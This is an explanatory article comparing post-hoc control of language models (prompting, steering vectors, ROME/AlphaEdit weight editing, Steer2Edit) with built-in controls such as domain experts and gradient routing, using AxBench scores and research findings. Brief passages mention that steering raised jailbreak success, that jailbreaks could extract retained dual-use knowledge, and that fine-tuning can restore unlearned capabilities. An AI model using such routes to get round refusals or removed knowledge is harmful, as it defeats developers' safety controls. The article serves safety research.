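# Building controllability into neural networks versus editing and steering them after training

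## Two ways to control a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets by training on examples. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in this way to continue text. Nobody writes their behavior line by line, so a developer can't change one part of it by editing a line of code. One option is to train the network without structural constraints and afterwards alter its weights or the numbers it computes while running. The other is to design the architecture and the training objective so that the controls exist from the start. Most language models today are built the first way. In 2026 several groups trained models the second way, so there is now some experimental evidence in the debate over which is better.

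### From text to scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's hidden state, and its values also go by the name of activations. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant architecture, each layer adds to the hidden state twice. An attention step adds information from other tokens in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the result of a calculation on that one token's state. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps in essentially this form:

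h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final hidden state is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers have added to it. A last matrix turns that state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, the software uses them to pick the next token, and the cycle repeats with the longer text. Because the hidden state is a running sum, anyone who operates the model can add their own term to it.

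Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and an optimizer adjusts all the weights to lower it. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and judgments of which replies are better. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put post-training at the final 1% of training tokens.

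Neither stage labels anything inside the network. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The pretraining loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, so two sets of weights that predict equally well get the same loss, even if their internals differ. For example, one could rotate the space of hidden states, which mixes all the numbers together, and adjust the neighboring weight matrices so that the predictions stay the same. So nothing in training ties the 212th number in a hidden state to legal topics. If the network has something like a dial for a topic, it lies along an unlabeled direction or across several components, and someone has to find it.

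Finding a concept's direction may be harder still if the network stores more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so the directions for many more concepts than that must overlap slightly, and a push along one disturbs others. The hypothesis would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It also motivates the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues stress that the superposition hypothesis remains unproven for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and they note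 that SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### One request, five routes

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants it to stop writing about tenancy law.

The easiest method is prompting, in which the company adds an instruction to the text the model receives. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect lasts only while the instruction is there. Serious comparisons use more than a one-line instruction. In the steering benchmark *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had another language model write a fuller prompt, sometimes with worked examples, and placed it before the user's question. The weakness of prompting is that a user can write a contrary instruction, because the user's messages arrive through the same input as the company's instruction.

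Fine-tuning changes the weights instead. The company collects questions about landlords and deposits, pairs them with replies that avoid the subject, and continues training the model on those pairs before deploying it. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a lighter method, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. The company can merge this correction into the model or keep it separate and swap it out.

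Activation steering changes the model's hidden states during generation without changing its weights. In the simplest version, the company runs the model on texts about tenancy law and on other texts, records the hidden states at one layer, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first to get a vector w. During generation, the software replaces each hidden state h at that layer with h + αw. A positive α pushes the output toward tenancy law, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train their vectors partly with an operation that subtracts only the portion of h that already points along w, so a hidden state with no such portion stays the same.

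Model editing, the fourth route, also changes weights, but only a few of them. The company looks for the weights that most affect what the model writes about tenancy law, then optimizes those and freezes the rest. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edits, which permanently update the weights, from scaling or zeroing an activation, which needs no training and happens at inference, when the model is used.

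Work on a built-in control starts before training. The developer might label the legal documents in the training data and reserve a module for them, a set of parameters that it can later switch off. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) does this for subjects such as virology. Or the developer might build a model that forms its predictions partly from scores for named concepts, which an operator can turn up or down, as in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). When the request comes in, the company changes a setting without further training. This works only if the developer gave tenancy law a module, or included it among the concepts, before the request.

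The five routes have different effects. A prompt or a steering vector can keep the subject out of the replies while the model still holds the knowledge, which is enough for a company that merely dislikes the topic. A developer worried about virology wants the knowledge itself removed. Switching off a module is meant to do this, and to remove the model's help on any neighboring question that depends on that knowledge.

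### What counts as built in

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the critical path of computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. An SAE trained on a finished model doesn't meet this test, because it gives a readable account of the hidden state but the model would write the same text without it. A layer of named concepts meets the test if every prediction must pass through it. Some designs add a side channel that lets information flow around the named concepts. The survey still counts these as intrinsic, though less faithful. That standard is lenient for anyone interested in control, because changing the named concepts doesn't affect the information in the side channel.

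The test concerns interpretability, so it can't sort controls on its own. A steering vector also changes the output when added to the hidden state. It differs from a built-in control because no part of training prepared the model to use that direction as a control. A built-in control is a means of changing a model's behavior that its architecture or training objective was designed to provide. A post-hoc intervention is a change made to a model that was trained without that change in mind. Prompting fits this division badly, because post-training teaches models to follow instructions. Castillo and colleagues nonetheless group it with the post-hoc methods, which makes sense where the network has no separate place for instructions.

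### Controllable, interpretable, well behaved

Control theory offers a more precise definition of what all these methods aim for. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation as a system with a starting state, a set of permitted inputs and a measured output. An output is reachable from a starting state if some sequence of inputs produces it. The system is controllable on a set of outputs if every output in the set is reachable from every starting state. For the company, reachability means that some setting keeps tenancy law out of one particular conversation. Controllability means that this is possible whatever the starting state, even when the conversation has already spent twenty messages on a withheld deposit. Cheng and colleagues add calibration, which means that the output is a direct function of the control, as with a dial with accurate markings. Most of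 their experiments used prompting, and they found that current language and image models were seldom controllable, even on simple tasks.

Controllability is different from good behavior. A model that never mentions tenancy law, whatever the input, would satisfy this company, but it would not be controllable on the pair "mentions it, does not mention it", because it cannot produce the first outcome. The next customer might be a housing charity that needs the model to discuss tenancy law. Castillo and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe their aim as a structure for control that does not commit the developer in advance to a particular set of values.

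Understanding a network also doesn't guarantee control of it. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can identify an internal mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behavior, and still fail to control that behavior reliably, because other components may also produce it. Control without understanding is more familiar, since anyone who writes a prompt relies on it. Many built-in designs aim for both understanding and control, so they need separate evidence that they are easy to interpret and that they are easy to steer.

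### Scoring on AxBench

Much of the evidence on steering strength comes from AxBench or a variant of it. Its task is the opposite of the company's request, since the model should work an unrelated concept into its reply while following an ordinary instruction. The benchmark has 500 concepts for each layer it tests, taken from lists of SAE features. For every concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions and generated replies at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

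A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, gives each reply three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2:

- **Concept:** 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears minimally or awkwardly, 2 if it fits in naturally.
- **Instruction:** how closely the reply relates to the instruction.
- **Fluency:** whether the text is natural, without errors or repetition.

The ratings are separate because, when the judge was prompted for all of them at once, it tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction. The fluency rating catches models that produce relevant fragments without forming sentences. The instruction rating is usually called instruction-following, but it is weaker than that name suggests. The judge is told to consider only whether the reply's topic is related to the instruction, not whether the reply is informative, so a wrong answer on the right subject can earn a 2.

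The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes out as

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of its inputs. Castillo and colleagues use a two-part version of the same idea, plotting the concept score against a quality score that is itself the harmonic mean of instruction and fluency. Suppose a steering method reaches 1.6 on concept and 0.4 on quality. The ordinary mean is 1.0, the same as for a method that scores 1.0 on both. The harmonic mean is 2 × 1.6 × 0.4 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.64. A method cannot make up for wrecked text by cramming in more of the concept.

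The order of averaging also affects the score. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each reply's ratings, then the ordinary mean over replies. If one reply gets 2 on every rating and another gets 0 for the concept but 2 on the rest, their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average to 1.0. Averaging each rating over the replies first, then taking the harmonic mean, would give 1.5. Readers therefore cannot calculate a published overall score from the published averages of its parts.

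To score suppression, which is what the company wants, Wu and colleagues subtract the concept rating from 2. They also rewrite the instructions to elicit the concept, because leaving tenancy law out of an answer about pancakes is not evidence of suppression.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes the original check of the judge, in which five people each rated 30 steered replies. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, compared with 0.57 among the people themselves, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judge is therefore about as good as one more human rater, but the humans agreed only moderately. Averaging over hundreds of concepts reduces random disagreement but not a bias that affects every reply, so small gaps between methods deserve little weight.

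### The dispute

Those who favor built-in control hold that later interventions come too late and work against what the network has already learned. Castillo and colleagues argue that post-training uses far less data to build an assistant on top of a text predictor optimized for something else, so the surrounding text can pull the model back to its earlier behavior. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability, has a similar weakness: Roland and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore what was removed. *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, from Guide Labs, a company that builds models with built-in control and so has an interest in the answer, states the position most bluntly, saying that for reliable, fine-grained control "the model has to be designed for it".

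One argument for controlling a network after training is flexibility, since a developer can take the strongest model available and add a control when it is needed. On AxBench, plain prompting beat every other method, and Wu and colleagues put the cost of a new concept with 144 training examples at less than one cent, without retraining the model itself. Constraints imposed during training also have a poor record. Gao and colleagues concede that models built to be transparent typically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, although they think recent designs have narrowed the gap.

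Advocates of the two approaches disagree on four questions. The first is how far each kind of control can change the output before the text becomes incoherent. The second is whether the control still works when a user tries to defeat it, or after further training. The third is how much capability the model loses, which only a comparison at equal data and compute can show. The fourth is whether developers can tell, before a long and expensive training run, which controls people will later want, since a built-in control is useful only if they can.

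## The case for intervening after training

A developer who steers or edits a model after training can start with the best one available, provided it has access to the weights, and doesn't have to repeat the training. Building in control usually requires a new pretraining run, and the resulting model has to compete with the best ordinary models. If a later intervention turns out badly, the developer can remove the steering vector or restore the original weights.

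Developers can also choose which behavior to change at any time. Barez and colleagues describe a medical AI assistant that tells a patient who fainted that morning to go to the hospital. When the patient objects that it was probably just stress, the assistant agrees. Developers tend to discover faults like this after release, and few would have thought to reserve a module for this one before pretraining. To build a steering vector against it, they need only contrasting examples and some averaging.

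Some researchers go further and hold that ordinary training already produces legible parts, in which case a special architecture has less to add.

### Making a steering vector

Barez and colleagues use the medical assistant to explain the usual recipe. The developer writes pairs of short texts. One text in each pair expresses the wanted behavior, such as keeping to an assessment under pushback, and the other expresses the unwanted behavior, such as changing the answer to please the user. With the hidden state taken at the final token of each text, the steering vector is the difference between the two groups' averages:

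w = (1/n) Σ h⁺ − (1/n) Σ h⁻

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states from the wanted and unwanted texts, and n is the number of pairs.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the two texts in which the assistant stands firm give the states (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and the two in which it gives way give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, −1, 0). With α = 0.5, adding αw turns a state of (0, 2, 5) into (1, 1.5, 5).

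The third number varied between texts but had the same average in both groups, so it canceled out of the vector. The method relies on this cancellation to isolate a behavior, but any other average difference between the groups remains in the vector. If the firm replies also happen to be more formal, w will push toward formality too, and there will be no way to tell from the calculation.

The developer still has to choose a steering strength. On the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that every increase in strength lowered the instruction rating, whichever steering method they used. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept rating rose at first and then fell, so beyond some strength, steering harder in those layers gives the developer less of the concept and a worse answer.

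### Steering through dictionary features

Difference-of-means steering needs examples of each new target, whereas an SAE supplies a ready-made list of candidate directions. Its encoder turns a hidden state into activations for thousands of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the state by multiplying each feature's direction by its activation and adding up the results. To steer toward baseball, an operator looks for a feature with a fitting label and uses its direction in place of w.

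The operator can simply add a multiple of that direction, as Wu and colleagues did in their main comparison. The alternative is clamping, which sets the feature's activation to a chosen value. *Steering LLMs?* describes the procedure. The software runs the SAE, notes the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to reconstruct, replaces the feature's activation z with the target value c, decodes, and adds the missing part back. Since the decoder only multiplies and adds, everything else cancels out. With d as the feature's direction, the new hidden state is

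h′ = h + (c − z)d

If the target is 100, the intervention adds 20 when the feature is at 80 and 100 when the feature is inactive. A fixed addition would change the feature by the same amount in both cases.

This method depends on the quality of the labels, which are usually a language model's guesses about what the texts that activate each feature have in common. A feature that is active on texts about baseball may still do little to make the model write about baseball. Wu and colleagues tried choosing features by how well they detected each concept in labeled examples, but these steered slightly worse than the original features.

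### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues ran the comparison on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 2 and are averaged over both models, except for full fine-tuning, which they tried only on the smaller model and with 20 concepts.

| Method | What it changes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | 0.894 |
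| LoReFT | Hidden states, through a trained low-rank correction | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | The weights, through a trained low-rank correction | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Hidden states, along one trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Hidden states, along one averaged vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Hidden states, along one dictionary direction | 0.165 |

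Apart from prompting, the two methods that need no training for each new concept score lowest. ReFT-r1, which trains a vector by gradient descent, scores more than twice as high as a difference of means and close to LoRA.

Prompting's lead also grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's fell from 0.57 to 0.52. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but stronger models follow instructions better, so prompting should improve as models do, while steering vectors might not. This weakens the case for steering more than the broader case for intervening after training, because anyone can write a prompt after training.

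Difference of means did much better at detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues used the same vectors to judge whether a passage contained a concept, by measuring how far its hidden states pointed along w. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a passage with the concept above one without it. Difference of means scored 0.942, the highest of all the methods, while SAE features scored 0.695. A direction can therefore be very good for detecting a concept even if it is poor at producing it.

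*Steering LLMs?* disputes the low SAE score and attributes it to the labels. The paper matched features to the tags that users put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. It counted how often each feature was active in each post, checked how well this predicted the tags, and kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs per forum after filtering out rare tags and features with little influence on the output. In several forums, the selected features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA did in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better.

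The LoRA score is not directly comparable, because it comes from the benchmark's original concepts and the new tags appear to be easier, since prompting also improved on them. But easier tags alone would not explain why the gap between prompting and SAE steering on the concept rating mostly closed. Bad labels probably caused much of the original failure. Even so, *Steering LLMs?* calls feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and describes it as more useful for research than for production.

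### Uneven effects and side effects

The formula h + αw adds the same vector to every hidden state, whether or not that state needs correcting. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect varied widely between inputs, even among those resembling the inputs used to make the vector. Barez and colleagues add that vectors often weaken on related but distinct tasks, which suggests that the vectors capture surface patterns in the examples. They recommend using steering alongside other changes rather than relying on it alone for safety.

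How much general ability a model loses when steered depends heavily on the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods on Llama-3.3-70B using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. With StMP, the model scored within about 3 points of the unsteered model. With StTP, it largely kept its ability when steered toward compassion but lost 16 points when steered toward honesty. StTP corrects hidden states that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and in this model neutral text fell on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the method steered harmless inputs strongly.

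Steering can also make a model less safe with little change in its scores on tests of general ability. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on trivia questions by less than 5%, and by 12.3 points at most, but it made jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeed more often. A developer who checked only general ability would have approved some of these vectors.

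### Editing a fact in the weights

Suppose the chat assistant from the tenancy-law example needs updating because the housing tribunal has moved from Leeds to York. Adding a vector to every reply is a poor way to correct one fact. Researchers developed model editing for this kind of problem.

Their methods rest on a particular interpretation of the MLP, or feed-forward layer. Zhang and colleagues explain that each neuron in the layer has two lists of weights, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming hidden state, and the neuron adds its value to the hidden state in proportion to that response. If sⱼ is the response of neuron j and vⱼ is its value, the layer's output is Σ sⱼvⱼ. The layer therefore resembles a dictionary in which many entries can match at once.

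Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this reading into an editing method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat the matrix W that holds the values as a memory. A list of neuron responses k represents the subject, here the tribunal, and the product Wk represents what the layer supplies about it. The method has four steps:

1. **Find a layer.** Causal tracing adds noise to the prompt so that the model loses the answer "Leeds", then restores the original activations one place at a time. The layer whose restoration best recovers the answer is the candidate.
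2. **Record the key.** The editor runs sentences that mention the tribunal and averages the neuron responses at the last token of its name. This gives k*.
3. **Find the new value.** An optimizer searches for an output v* that makes the model continue with "York".
4. **Change the matrix.** A closed-form update makes W return v* for k*.

The update is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired output and the current one. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit works for the tribunal. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and directs the change away from them.

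Without C, an edit to one subject can change others. If the tribunal's key is (1, 0), the update adds to each subject's output the gap multiplied by the first number of its key. If the county court's key is (0.6, 0.8), its output therefore shifts by 60% of the gap, even though the edit was meant only for the tribunal. ROME's use of C reduces this leakage on average but does not eliminate it. MEMIT (2023), a successor by the same group, spreads the change over several layers and inserts thousands of facts in one calculation.

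Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) address the leakage in *AlphaEdit*. They collect the keys of knowledge the model should keep, find the directions at right angles to all of them (the null space), and project every update onto those directions before applying it. In the example, the direction at right angles to the county court's key is (0.8, −0.6). An update that adds the gap multiplied by (first number − 0.75 × second number) still gives the tribunal its full correction. It leaves the county court's output unchanged because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. In a real model, the guarantee covers only the keys in the collected sample, and it is approximate because few directions are exactly at right angles to so many keys.

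### How well edits hold

Barez and colleagues report that the early editing methods ROME and MEMIT substantially harmed models' general capabilities. Repeated edits do more harm because each edit slightly affects other keys, and these effects accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used the two methods to edit one fact after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and general skills, then collapsed abruptly.

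Barez and colleagues judge that AlphaEdit and a later method, CrispEdit, have largely reduced the side effects of editing, though they still consider steering more effective. It is hard to say how well editing works, partly because of how it has been tested. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, pointed out that many earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word while checking whether it could produce that answer. When the model had to write the answer unaided, single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with roughly 96% in earlier studies. The methods they tested failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits.

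An edit can change the target fact and still leave the model inconsistent. If an edit changes the tribunal's location to York, the model's answers about the nearest railway station and directions for visitors should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits to test for such related changes, and the leading editing methods failed to produce them consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits. A model can reason from a fact stated in its prompt, whereas ROME optimizes only for an output that produces the word "York".

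ROME's first step, causal tracing, has a further problem. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal-tracing results with the success of edits at each layer. They found that the tracing results were essentially no help in choosing the best layer to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers far from where tracing placed it, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing result did. Editing can evidently work even when the explanation of where the fact is stored is wrong or incomplete.

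One likely reason is redundancy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Restoring one layer may be enough to bring an answer back even though other layers also carry it, and an edit may override the old answer without changing the part of the model that supplied it.

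In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues separated the components that look up a fact from those that mainly affect the final output. Edits confined to the lookup components held up better when the question format changed, and they caused fewer side effects. Locating a fact can therefore help with editing it, if the method identifies the mechanism that retrieves it. The result of Hase and colleagues still counts against the common practice of finding the point with the strongest effect on the output and assuming the fact is stored there.

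### Turning steering vectors into edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) combine steering and editing in *Steer2Edit*. They object that activation steering pushes the whole hidden state although only some components produce the behavior. They also note that changing activations during generation complicates the optimized software that runs large models, which is designed for a fixed sequence of calculations. Their method uses the steering vector as a diagnostic, then changes the weights.

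For each attention head and each MLP neuron, Sun and colleagues take the component's average output and compute the cosine of its angle with the steering vector. The result, g, runs from −1 to 1. A positive g means that the component contributes to the behavior on average, and a negative g means that it works against it. The size of the edit is then

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − t, 0) / c

where t is a threshold and c limits the total change. With t = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a component with g = 0.3 gets an edit of 0.4, one with g = −0.2 gets −0.2, and one with g = 0.05 gets none. The edit itself is the product of two vectors. One makes the component write only along the steering direction. The other makes the change depend on the input, so that it is largest on inputs where the component's own output already points most strongly along that direction. The calculation needs no further training, although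 choosing good values for the threshold and the limit takes a search on held-out data.

Sun and colleagues compared the edits with the best of three steering methods on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, such as grade-school math and programming questions, the edits did 17.2% better at refusing harmful requests under jailbreak attack, 9.8% better at preferring true answers, and 12.2% better at shortening the model's reasoning. On one of the two models in the refusal test, a simple steering method did about as well as the edits.

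The edits also showed that refusal and truthfulness depended mostly on a few attention heads, while the length of the reasoning depended on MLP neurons spread over many layers. Two of the steering methods acted on a single layer and barely shortened the reasoning. A developer who looks for one layer that controls a behavior may fail because no single layer controls it.

The line between editing and steering is thinner than the names suggest. Suppose an edit adds the product ukᵀ to a weight matrix W. For any input x,

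(W + ukᵀ)x = Wx + (k·x)u

so the edited layer adds the vector u with a strength that depends on x. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, used this equivalence to explain a widely shared experiment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the math of a small Qwen model by writing a program that changed its weights, with no training. Astra's instructions mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops, but did not say how to fix this. Astra confirmed the problem in the model's output, generated short texts with and without repetition, built a direction from them and applied it to the weights. Wang and colleagues showed that the result is activation steering with a strength that varies with the input. They then improved on it by training the part that sets the strength. Given a hint about the problem, an AI model had devised a working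 intervention, which makes choosing a target late cheaper still.

### Legible neurons

All these methods have to find what to change in a network whose parts have no labels. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that those parts are far more readable than researchers had believed, and that the field, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence for superposition. On this view, researchers should study the neurons themselves and don't need to train an SAE to disentangle them first.

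The evidence from language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one considers.

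Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests of the claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from the same company, Goodfire. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons known as experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

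*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result. It counts the neurons that each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Each neuron may still be easy to read, but explaining one prediction may involve hundreds of thousands of them, and a developer who wants to change the prediction has to know which ones to change.

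Shone and Dunlap's study of fact recall supports both sides of this debate. The neurons behind a fact mostly represent related concepts, so researchers can interpret how the model recalls it. But because the fact depends on many neurons, it is still not easy to remove.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model that served as a standard test case for early interpretability research, made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements that researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. Between 99% and 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. This supports intervening after training, because the layer became readable without anyone designing it to be. But it also gives some support to building in controllability. The architecture determined whether the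 layer was readable, so a developer who designs for readability is at least adjusting something that affects it.

### Unreliable directions

Steering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. It implies that a larger multiple of a direction means more of the concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) reports counterexamples to both in common language models.

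In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector and four strengths at which to apply it. At each strength, the vector steered the model toward a different one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not toward the others. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well toward their own task, but adding them together steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

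One might object that gradient descent found these vectors because Hewitt optimized for them, and that a vector from averaged examples or from an SAE would be more natural. Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, that trained vectors tend to steer better than averaged ones, and that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it. The reply is fair, but the experiments prove only that a direction can behave this way, not how often this happens by accident. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear and that adding vectors often works well.

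Cammarata and Hewitt can both be right, because Cammarata describes neurons that training produced and the rest of the network uses, while Hewitt describes arbitrary directions that an outsider adds to the hidden state and that did not occur in training. If both are right, editing a neuron with a known function may be safer than adding a vector, provided that the function accounts for enough of the behavior.

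Hewitt advises developers to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complex way, and to put their effort into strong evaluations. The need for this evaluation reduces the advantage of being able to add controls at will. A developer with 20 steering vectors has 190 pairs to consider, or 1,710 combinations if each vector can be set to three strengths. Given Hewitt's second experiment, good results for each vector alone do not guarantee good results for any of these combinations.

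## The case for separate, removable modules

Steering and editing both require first finding what to change. Advocates of removable modules want to avoid that search. They argue that a capability learned throughout a network is hard to remove, so the developer should decide before training which part of the network will learn it, and switch that part off when necessary.

Ordinary training scatters capabilities because every example can change every weight. A training step has a forward pass, in which the network makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, or how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A virology paper therefore changes the same weights as recipes and court rulings do. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) calls unlearning after standard training "fundamentally limited" because memorized content and general ability become entangled. Shone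 and Dunlap's finding that recalling a fact depends on many neurons also suggests that training scatters what a network learns.

The argument matters most for dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity lab that needs a model with advanced virology knowledge, while other customers get a version without it. Training the model to refuse virology questions would leave the knowledge in the model, where a jailbreak could extract it.

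### One expert per domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) sorted their training text into eight domains by origin, including court opinions, medical papers, product reviews and Reddit comments. They replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight parallel MLPs, called experts, one for each domain. During training, each document's domain label selected the expert, so every token of a court opinion passed through only the legal expert. All domains shared the attention steps and the embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token.

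Because a user's text arrives without a domain label, the model estimates the probability of each domain from how well each expert has predicted the text so far. It then averages the experts' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. A developer can remove a domain by leaving its expert out of the average, or add one by copying the expert closest to the new domain and training only the copy.

On average, removing a domain's expert brought the model most of the way to the performance of one that had never trained on that domain. But Gururangan and colleagues warn that removal doesn't guarantee the domain's content is gone, because the shared attention and embedding weights also learned from it.

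The design has another weakness when domains differ greatly in size. Each expert must learn grammar and common facts from its own domain. An expert trained on billions of words of court opinions can do this, but a small domain may supply too little text. In the main experiments of Roland and colleagues, virology supplied only about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. When they tried DEMix on children's stories, with four small topics and one large general group, it predicted the general stories only as well as an ordinary model that had completed a quarter of its training.

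### Choosing what each example may change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control the backward pass instead. The whole network helps to predict every text, but the label of the text determines which parts may learn from it. At chosen places, their software replaces an activation a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The two terms always add up to a, so the prediction doesn't depend on m. With m = 1, the gradient passes through as usual. With m = 0, it stops there, and the weights that produced a learn nothing through that route.

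Gradient routing can tie a chosen number in a model's hidden state to a topic, which ordinary training does not do. In a 20-layer model, wherever the next word was "California", Cloud and colleagues let gradients through only the first number of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. Afterward, adding a value to that number made the model write about California. The number works like a steering vector built in during training, so the researchers did not have to search for it. It also became linked to words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

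Cloud and colleagues make knowledge removable by routing it to reserved neurons during training and deleting those neurons afterward. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.7 on text about hazardous biology and by slightly more, 1.9, on ordinary web text. The model needed a short round of fine-tuning to recover its general ability. The reserved neurons had been active on every text during training, so the rest of the network probably came to depend on them.

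Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addresses this dependence during training. It reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer (64 of 2,048 neurons and one of 32 heads in one test). On text labeled as general, SGTM sets the reserved parts to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. On text about the unwanted subject, the whole network contributes to the prediction, but only the reserved parts learn. Text without a confident label updates the whole network.

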